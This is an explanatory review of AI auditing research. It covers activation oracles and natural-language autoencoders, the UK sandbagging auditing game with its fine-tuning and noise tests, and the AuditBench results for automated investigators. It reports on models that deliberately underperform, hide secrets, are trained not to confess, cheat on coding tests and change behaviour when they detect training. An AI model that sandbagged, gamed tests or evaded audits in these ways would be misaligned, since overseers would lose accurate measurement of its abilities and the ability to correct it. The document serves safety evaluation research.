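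Activation oracles can also answer questions by reconstructing part of the original text from an activation, a weakness researchers call text inversion. They can do this because most of their training consists of predicting words near an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a test of the released Qwen3 oracles, attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion. An auditor could get the same information by reading the transcript. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles gave confident but made-up ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on text the studied model had written and on questions that text inversion cannot answer.

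Text inversion does not explain every result. Torrielli and colleagues used released NLAs to recover secret words that the models had learned never to say, and the facts about fictional people were not in the prompts either. These cases show that explainers can extract hidden information, but an auditor cannot determine from them whether a particular answer is an example of it.

### Checking an explanation

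The simplest check is whether a claim also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such repeated claims were more likely to be true, and that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. They also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results varied too much to determine whether any single claim was true.

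A stronger check is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA description indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the resulting activations as a steering vector. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. These results show that the activation affects the behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering vector encodes the content of the edit, so the model may be responding to it as it would to a new instruction.

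With oracles, an auditor can also estimate how strongly the evidence favours one answer over another. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on models with secret words. Having the oracle score each answer on a list of possible answers gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. The auditor must write that list in advance, so the method doesn't help when the auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to look for.

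Developers could also train explainers to make fewer false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a study with Anthropic's involvement, added a short final training stage in which a language-model judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. The claims that the judge could check became substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the same rewards throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Longer training of the usual kind did not reliably help either. Scores on some of the study's auditing tests fell while the reconstructions kept improving.

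The same study tested whether NLA descriptions add information to the transcript. Qwen3-8B identified when a book was written, or a writer's age group or native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did much better than Qwen3-8B when it read only the text. An auditor should therefore compare an explainer with the best available reader of the transcript, not just with the model under study. Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

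Their work suggests that auditors could inspect long transcripts with fewer descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result and its reply didn't disclose this. Descriptions of averaged activations revealed the invention more often than descriptions of single tokens, as long as the averaged passage was no longer than the invented one. But averaging made secret words harder to find, because the evidence was mostly at the very start of the model's reply.

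An explainer's failure to mention a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw is absent. Oracles usually start as copies of the model under study, and they can also learn its secrecy. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles trained on activations from models with a secret word. These oracles could identify the word but did not reveal it. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might treat an NLA description as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

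### Use by Anthropic and by outsiders

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now monitors its own models in production using methods that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason Lindsey gives for using them anyway is that the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

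An outside auditor has even more reason to be cautious than Anthropic's researchers, who could check an NLA's suggestions against training data, attribution graphs and earlier versions of the model. The auditor may have none of these. With a few weeks of staff time, the auditor can use an explainer to choose which behaviours to investigate, then look for a transcript that demonstrates a suspected flaw without relying on the explainer.

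Applying this method to open models takes little computing power. An auditor can download Anthropic's four NLAs, as well as Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic also released its code for training NLAs, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration of them.

A closed model needs its own explainer, which is usually a modified copy of the model. Sharing that copy would give away most of what the developer wants to protect, so the developer would have to train and run the explainer itself or let the auditor do so on the developer's machines. Alternatively, the developer could supply saved activations for the auditor to train a smaller model as the explainer. Karvonen and colleagues' method would require activations for about a million examples, far more than an auditor needs to fit a probe.

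The developer may not have to repeat this work for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train their NLAs from early versions of a Claude model and report that these seem to work on other versions, though they did not study this carefully. An auditor who relies on the developer's explainer would still want to test it on known cases. For example, the auditor could ask the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model with a secret the auditor chooses, then check whether the explainer reveals it.

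## Fine-tuning and added noise, tested in the UK sandbagging game

Steering changes a model's activations during a reply without changing its weights. Two other tests, which look for sandbagging (performance below a model's true ability), change the weights. In one-example fine-tuning, the auditor trains the model on a single correct solution and checks whether its test scores jump. In noise testing, the auditor adds random numbers to the weights and checks whether performance improves.

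*AI Sandbagging* points out that developers, as well as models, may have incentives to produce low scores. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides such an ability could be deployed with too few. Taylor and colleagues add that sandbagging could arise by mistake, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it.

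### How the two tests work

One-example fine-tuning trains a model on a single worked solution, which contains too little to teach it chemistry or programming. If the model's score on a whole chemistry test then rises sharply, the model probably had the ability already.

Taylor and colleagues' auditors looked for a test question that Claude Opus 4 consistently answered correctly and the suspect model consistently got wrong. They trained the suspect model on Claude's solution 64 times, saved five copies during training, ran the full test on each copy and kept the best score. For a 70-billion-parameter model, testing five copies on 1,000 short questions takes about 15 minutes on an H100, much longer than the training. The auditors used eight H200s, mainly for their memory.

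The noise test assumes that a habit of underperforming is more fragile than the ability it hides. Small random changes to the weights might then disrupt the habit first, so that scores rise before heavier noise ruins the model altogether. The auditor tries several strengths of noise $\sigma$ and several random seeds $s$, measures the accuracy $A(\sigma, s)$ each time, and calculates the improvement ratio

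$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma,\,s} A(\sigma, s)}{\text{mean}_{s}\, A(0, s)}$$

which is the best accuracy in any run divided by the average accuracy without noise. If a model scores 40% without noise and 50% in its best noisy run, the ratio is 1.25.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which introduced the test, found that adding noise often improved the performance of sandbagging models, while other models got steadily worse. It called this pattern a "reliable, model-agnostic signal".

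Both tests keep the best of several results, which exaggerates any improvement. Suppose noise has no effect on a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and an auditor tests it 20 times, on 100 new questions each time. The best of the 20 scores is typically about 59%, which gives a ratio of about 1.19 without any sandbagging. An auditor therefore needs to know what ratios harmless models produce under the same procedure.

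### Five models and two teams

Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, reported their auditing game in December 2025. The red and blue teams had three or four people each. The blue team had to decide whether each of the five models was sandbagging and, if so, on which tests.

The blue team had the weights of all five models but did not know how the red team had made them. To imitate an audit of a single model, the rules barred the blue team from comparing the five with one another or working out which public models they came from. It could compare them only with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be harmless. The red team could not train its models directly against white-box detectors, but it could give them behaviors that it expected to interfere with such detectors.

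The red team chose five tests: reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), programming problems (BigCodeBench), hacking exercises in which the model searches a computer system for a hidden "flag" (Intercode CTF), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), and tic-tac-toe against a perfect player. It trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to perform like a weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. Cedar did this on a broad range of tests, and Oak did it only on the hacking exercises.

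In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and fit probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. Time spent preparing tools before the game did not count toward these hours. The table gives the team's overall credence, the probability it assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | Credence, first phase | Credence, second phase |
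|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only; also used double negatives and repeated answer options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; had the same odd habits as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; occasionally switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

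The team correctly classified one model in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple), based on the game's thresholds of 90% for sandbaggers and 50% for harmless models. The team's credences may overstate its confidence, because these thresholds gave it a reason to choose extreme figures.

### The first phase, without training

The blue team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, and both misled it. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its verdict on Oak was correct but rested partly on a mistake, because it was most confident (92%) that Oak sandbagged on the reasoning puzzles, where Oak did not sandbag.

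Cedar's transcripts showed no sign of sandbagging, because its errors were typical of a weaker model. The harmless models Baobab and Yew looked more suspicious. An AI agent that searched Baobab's science answers for such signs cited its score of 49.9% as evidence, because getting almost exactly half right looked deliberate. Yew drew suspicion by repeating commands that had already failed, since the team expected more from what appeared to be a model with 73 billion parameters. But Yew's extra layers leave its calculations the same as those of the reference model the team trusted.

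The team also tried 16 additional system prompts, ranging from encouragement to Bible passages. They reasoned that irrelevant text should not help an honest model, so an improvement would be suspicious. But several harmless models improved, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. After the game, the researchers found no significant difference in average gain between sandbagged tests and the others.

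Linear probes were arguably the most successful method in this phase. The team trained them to separate honest from deceptive instructions, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, though doing so would have improved its predictions somewhat.

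The blue team had some reason for doubt. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team noticed this but had no straightforward way to correct for it. Maple's scores were high compared with the blue team's baseline, a small set of ordinary conversations. This false alarm disappeared after the game, when the researchers used the larger and more varied Alpaca collection as the baseline instead, a change that would have needed almost no extra computing power.

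The team did avoid one mistake by testing its probes. It instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. Oak's score did not rise, so the team disregarded that probe. Later analysis confirmed that Oak's probes gave no higher scores when it was sandbagging than when the trigger had unlocked its full ability. One possible reason is that a model can fail at hacking exercises without saying anything false. After the game, the team trained new probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. These did about as well as the originals on Cedar and also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

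Probe scores were also hard to present as evidence. A referee had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility, and a raised score from a probe that nobody fully understands is less convincing than a transcript of an obviously deliberate error. The team had found such errors in a practice round with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, the team caught one of that round's two sandbaggers and cleared all three harmless models, none of which had odd habits.

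### The second phase, with training

The blue team changed its mind about Cedar once it could fine-tune the models. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training on one example from the same test, including runs the researchers completed after the game. A dagger marks tests on which the model sandbagged by at least 10 percentage points. Dashes mark combinations left out of the game, in some cases because the red team's training had lowered a harmless model's score and nobody could rule out that it was now sandbagging.

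| Model | Reasoning | Programming | Hacking | Science | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 75 → 92† | 44 → 53 | 31 → 59† | 37 → 54 | 59 → 100† |
| Oak | 80 → 87 | 53 → 59 | 28 → 64† | 49 → 54 | – |
| Baobab | 92 → 92 | 53 → 55 | – | 55 → 65 | 28 → 98 |
| Maple | 91 → 91 | 57 → 57 | – | 49 → 54 | 5 → 59 |
| Yew | 63 → 69 | 40 → 40 | 18 → 25 | 26 → 35 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (reference) | 61 → 71 | 39 → 47 | 21 → 25 | 30 → 36 | 97 → 100 |
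| Llama 3.3 70B (original of Cedar and Oak) | 89 → 91 | 48 → 50 | 57 → 63 | 50 → 55 | 100 → 100 |

Cedar's large gains raised the team's credence that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Maple gained nothing on reasoning or programming and only 5 points on science, which helped to clear it. Oak's score on the hacking exercises more than doubled. Taylor and colleagues believe this result would have convinced the team, but it came too late. The team ran out of time to train any model on the tests that involve tools (the hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe). It did not train Yew at all.

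To fill the gap, the team checked whether training on one test improved scores on another. This worked for Cedar, whose hacking score rose by 17 percentage points and tic-tac-toe score by 41 after training on a science example. But it misled the team about Oak. Training on reasoning and programming examples did not raise Oak's hacking score, so the team lowered its credence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, which turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. If a model sandbags on only one kind of task, training it on another kind may not improve its score, so an auditor needs an example from every kind of task that matters.

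The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had uncovered hidden abilities in earlier studies. In the game, it produced no gains, and most scores fell.

False alarms remained a problem for one-example training. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. The reference model gained 10 points on reasoning, which made the team less willing to treat such gains as proof. Tic-tac-toe was useless for this test because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

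Excluding tic-tac-toe, though, no harmless model gained more than 10 points on any test, while the three marked gains were 17, 28 and 36. A threshold of 15 points would have flagged both sandbaggers and none of the harmless models. But such a threshold is easy to choose after seeing the answers, and three cases are too few to rely on. An auditor could set a better one by running the same procedure on a few dozen open models that nobody suspects of sandbagging, which would take little computing power.

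That calibration would have to cover repeated runs as well as different models. Yew and Llama 3.1 8B perform the same calculation, yet fine-tuning on one example raised Llama's programming score by 8 points and didn't raise Yew's. Yew's extra layers and the different training settings may explain the gap, but the gap still shows how much a harmless model's gain can depend on the details of training.

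The game took 240 person-hours, or 48 per model, and more time would probably have improved the result. Taylor and colleagues think that with the missing training runs the team would likely have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew. Baobab would still have been difficult. The team also didn't have time to search for the best layer for its probes. For an auditor with a few weeks and a few GPUs, this suggests starting with one-example training on every test and spending less time on transcripts and prompts, at least when the developer permits fine-tuning.

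### Noise and sparse autoencoders, tried afterwards

The researchers tried the noise test only after the blue team had learned the answers. They added the noise through low-rank adapters instead of changing every weight separately, after checking that this method reproduced the earlier results on models instructed to sandbag. Noise typically doubled those models' scores. For Cedar and Oak, the average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tests where they were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two sets of ratios overlapped so much that an auditor could learn little from a single ratio.

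Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on both the reasoning puzzles and the science questions. But noise also tended to raise Cedar's scores, though often by less, when the trigger had already unlocked its full ability.

The researchers then compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama on the same test. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was about the same whether or not the model was sandbagging. The noise test therefore seems to detect that a model is performing below its potential, whether deliberately or not. Ordinary fine-tuning can lower a score by accident, and noise may partly reverse that too.

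Noise testing is also less convenient than one-example training for long tasks, because it requires many runs and each run on an agentic test, such as the hacking exercises, can involve a long series of commands. Its main advantage is that it needs no correct solutions, so an auditor could use it on problems that nobody available can solve.

The researchers also examined Cedar and Oak with Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model both came from. On all 100 everyday requests tested, Cedar's ten strongest features included one described as explaining a programming error. Oak's ten strongest included a feature for rejecting the user's request on 60 of the 100, although the requests were harmless. The original Llama's strongest features on the same requests mostly concerned things like step-by-step reasoning.

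An auditor who saw only the suspect model could easily have misread such features. On the game's tests, the strongest feature in the original Llama was associated with explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, though it refused nothing. The blue team might have taken this as a sign that the model was sandbagging, though it was not. The researchers did not apply SAEs to Baobab, Maple or Yew, which came from other models, so they could not measure false alarms. They disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the team.

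### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Taylor and colleagues concluded that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. To remove it, a developer or auditor trains the model on correct examples before measuring its abilities. It doesn't matter if a harmless model also improves, because the aim is to measure each model's full ability. To detect sandbagging, an auditor must also explain the improvement, and a harmless model that had never shown its full ability can look much like a sandbagger.

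Fine-tuning worked well at removing the sandbagging. After training on one example per test, Cedar came within 4 percentage points of the original Llama's score on all five tests when both had the same training. Oak reached 64% on the hacking exercises, compared with 63% for the original. But the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak's secret trigger raised its score only from 28% to 41%, so most of its improvement to 64% came from something other than undoing the planted flaw.

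Whether training or detection is more useful depends on what the auditor has to establish. To judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, an auditor needs the score after training, and the reason for the lower score before training matters little. Detection is needed to investigate whether a developer submitted a doctored model or whether a model has learned to deceive its testers. Taylor and colleagues also want better detection so that developers can learn whether sandbagging is occurring and check that their attempts to remove it have worked.

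Some safety assessments already include training a model to show the most it can do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other leading models.

The game provides limited evidence that removal would work on a model with a natural flaw. It involved ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a success rate. All the sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B, and every test had clear right answers. The planted habit may also have been easier to undo than a natural one, but harder to detect, because Cedar and Oak did not need to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to work this out might leave traces in its chain of thought.

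### Later work on hidden abilities

Studies published in 2026 mostly support fine-tuning for recovering hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method. The evidence also covers models that resist reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the successful ones. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) studied models that withheld an ability during this kind of training, which can't strengthen good answers that a model never tries.

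Fine-tuning avoids the problem by supplying good answers. In one of Jang and colleagues' experiments, training on solutions from a smaller model restored the suppressed programming scores within about 100 steps, after reinforcement learning had failed. Moderate noise also raised these scores, though stronger noise ruined them. This response was clearer than the one Taylor and colleagues saw in Cedar and Oak. Jang and colleagues call their results "encouraging but expected", because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to underperform through narrow training.

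Editing a model's activations also recovers the ability, without changing the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that editing activations at selected places worked as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice tests. It tested 11 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, all trained to hide their ability unless they received a password. The edit adds little to the computation needed to run the model. It could also reveal which models were sandbagging, even on new sets of questions, but this did not extend to models that sandbagged by a different mechanism. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that such edits require access to a model's internals, and that an auditor with the weights can already use fine-tuning. Such edits may be most useful to an auditor who can edit activations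 but has no permission to train.

All these methods are harder to apply when nobody can supply or recognise correct answers. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues examined this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming, then tried to recover its ability with help from weaker models. The news site The Decoder reported that fine-tuning on ten verified examples recovered 83% to 99% of the lost performance. An outside auditor could often obtain ten verified answers by paying a specialist for a day or two.

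Without verified answers, the result depended on which model supervised the training. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4o-mini recovered 85% to 94%, but with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, recovery in mathematics fell to 40%. Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning brought recovery to between 88% and 99%, even with the weaker supervisor. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write answers that merely convinced its supervisor.

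Imitation may also work less well on future models. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* notes that such models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, in which case nobody could write demonstrations in the model's own style. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar concern that training current reasoning models on another model's solutions could harm their distinctive way of working.

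The most serious weakness Ryd and colleagues found is that a model that can tell when it is in training can answer correctly then, leaving little to correct, and go back to sandbagging afterwards. When the researchers gave their model clues that distinguished training from ordinary use, recovery with the weaker supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The training therefore has to look like ordinary use, down to the system prompt and request format. A developer knows these details, but an outside auditor would usually have to ask for them.

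## AuditBench: which tools help an automated auditor

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answers can't play again. In the 2025 game that Goyal and colleagues describe, three of four teams found the planted objective. The team limited to queries did not, but access to internals wasn't the only difference between the teams. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools helped auditors win this game in earlier experiments by leading them to the misaligned training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

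Researchers can repeat an auditing game as often as they like when the auditor is a language model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools that solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At 13% each, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the pooling lost some correct findings.

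AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, uses an automated investigator to compare tools on a larger set of models.

### The models and the investigator

Each of AuditBench's 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model praises the work of Anthropic researchers whatever its quality, another invents citations about AI safety, and another quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. All 56 are fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

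The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted it with either 6,000 conversations, half of them about ordinary topics, or 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, which describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. They then trained the model not to confess using either supervised fine-tuning on interrogations with every admission edited out, or KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what not to write. Before the training against confession, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

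The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a budget of 25,000 tokens per run. It kept a log of its observations and a list of suspected behaviours, and ended by making up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour.

AuditBench tested chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools, running each setup 16 times per model. That makes 11,648 runs and about 290 million investigator tokens if every run used its full budget. An outside auditor checking one model with one tool would need only 400,000 tokens for 16 runs.

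### Better prompts beat access to activations

With chat alone, the investigator could set the system prompt, send messages and hold long conversations. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs, mostly when the behaviour, such as flattery, appeared in almost every reply.

Three of the tools changed how the model produced text: prefilling, text completion (the model continues raw text with no chat formatting) and user-turn sampling (the model writes the user's next message). None of them helped when the investigator had to write every input itself, but they helped a great deal when an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results. The investigator could add a hint about what to look for.

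| Tool, in addition to chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling, with the investigator writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that runs automated test conversations | 30.9% |
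| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The extra compute needed is small. Llama 3.3 70B generates a batch of 100 replies, of up to 128 tokens each, in a few seconds on two H100s.

The five white-box tools were activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, the easiest group to audit, the tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same supervised training, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. Activation oracles and a steering vector built from prefilled replies did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any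 group.

One reader of Sheshadri and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong was surprised by this result, because the training against confession had targeted questioning, not activation-reading, and so should have hurt the black-box tools more. The reader took the result as evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another replied that it was mainly evidence against the current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what access to internals allows.

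The comparison was also uneven because the SAE, oracle and logit lens tools always returned readings from the same 50 prompts, which the investigator could not change. The best black-box tools produced new prompts on demand, so the investigator could use them to follow up a suspicion. A behaviour that depends on a particular topic or user may leave no trace in activations from unrelated prompts. An auditor who applied an SAE or an oracle to prompts chosen to test a suspicion might do better than these figures suggest.

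### From a useful clue to a correct finding

SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. In the easiest group, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the investigator to keep asking about AI policy until it established that the model was biased against regulating AI in particular.

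The auditor got a topic from the feature list, then found the proof through ordinary conversation. Other tools could supply the topic too. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with an auxiliary model each did so in 15. The researchers chose this case as an example of a tool making a difference, so it is not typical of SAEs.

User-turn sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages itself, was the tool that worked on the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped. The model behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic, which an auditor has no particular reason to do. But the user messages it wrote came from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, much like those in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different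 companies. This approach succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with supervised training against confession.

Often, however, a tool produced good evidence and the investigator still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the evidence separately, they showed each tool's output to a model that knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output pointed to that behaviour. They then looked for reasons the investigator had not used the evidence.

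The simplest reason was that the investigator didn't use its tools enough. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill replies, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. The auxiliary model solved this by doing the repetitive work.

Some tools also drew the investigator away from methods that worked. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with the model that defers to users who are wrong, which the investigator identified in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it identified a model that puts animal welfare first in 37 runs, down from 60. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigator's results more, because the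 steered models often reported faults they did not have.

Even a clear clue can be hard to interpret, because it is much easier to recognise evidence of a known behaviour than to infer an unknown one from the same evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool reported a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator reported this as sycophancy.

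An auditing team can expect the same difficulties when it adopts a new inspection tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the SAE and oracle outputs in several stages before their agent could use them, and they tuned the filters on models whose behaviours they knew. A team with a few weeks of staff time would need to reserve some of it for this preparation.

### Sampling controls as a form of access

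The three best tools are black-box in the sense that the auditor sees only text, but they require control over the input that customers often lack. Prefilling requires a service that accepts a partly written reply, which some commercial interfaces do. The other two methods depend on the markers that a commercial chat service puts around every message to show who is speaking. Text completion requires leaving these markers out, and user-turn sampling requires ending the input with the marker that opens a user's turn. Few commercial interfaces let customers do either with a chat model.

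Sheshadri and colleagues say their chat-only setting is similar to what most commercial interfaces offer, so the relevant success rate for an auditor with an ordinary customer account is 35.5%, not 58.0%. An auditor of an open-weight model automatically has all three controls.

For a closed model, the developer would have to enable these controls. Doing so would reveal no weights or activations and would need almost no extra computing power. Attackers use prefilling to get around safety training, which gives developers some reason to withhold the controls from the public, but less reason to withhold them from a known auditor under contract. An agreement that promises "black-box access" may not include the controls, so the auditor should ask for each one by name.

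Developers can also make automated audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments and used it to test whether models cheat on coding tasks. The average score for how well its transcripts could pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly. An outside auditor would usually have to ask the developer for such material.

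### How much the planted flaws affect the ranking

Text completion's 58.0% success rate comes mostly from the document-trained models. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those given supervised training against confession and 82.6% on those given KTO. If the overall rate is a plain average over the four equal groups, the tool succeeded in about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 may well write something similar when asked to continue a text. A commercial model with an accidental flaw would not normally have trained on documents describing that flaw.

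The transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. The table's ranking of tools is therefore weak evidence about models of this kind.

The groups may differ partly because some models show their behaviours more strongly than others. Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not equalise this strength. Strength is probably not the whole explanation, because the training method also mattered in their own matched models. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's replies were usually much harder to read than the model they imitated.

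Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Such damage could make a white-box tool look worse than it is, though the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations could have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that reported only whether the planted behaviour was present. A later check of three AuditBench models found that they retained 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests, though they sometimes invented facts or strayed off topic.

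That check followed the discovery of a more serious fault. In the first version of the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, some models ended their replies with an invented user message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Their March 2026 post, which reports results from before the correction, gives about 37% for chat alone, so this part of the result hardly changed.

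AuditBench also does not measure how often the investigator would accuse a sound model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. In the UK sandbagging game, false alarms on harmless models were among the blue team's main problems. A human auditor who received ten guesses would have to test each one, and even with the best tool there would be, on average, a 42% chance that none was right.

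### Newer tools on the same models

Several teams have since tried other methods on AuditBench. The introspection adapter, which Shenoy, Yang and colleagues describe in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), is the most successful of these on the original investigator's test. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single low-rank adapter that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. The adapter can also be added to new models fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B.

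The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box one. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, because the comparison figures do not match the corrected AuditBench results, in which text completion reached 58.0%. The adapter could also partly detect the sandbaggers from the UK game. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies from Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging, but it did not describe what the two models were actually doing.

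An introspection adapter takes a lot of preparation and works only on models fine-tuned from the same original. It is also less effective for behaviours that the original already had. When Shenoy and colleagues built an adapter on a model that already had one of two AuditBench behaviours, it reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of replies, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later. A developer could prepare an adapter once and use it on many fine-tuned versions of a model, and an outside auditor could do the same for a popular open model.

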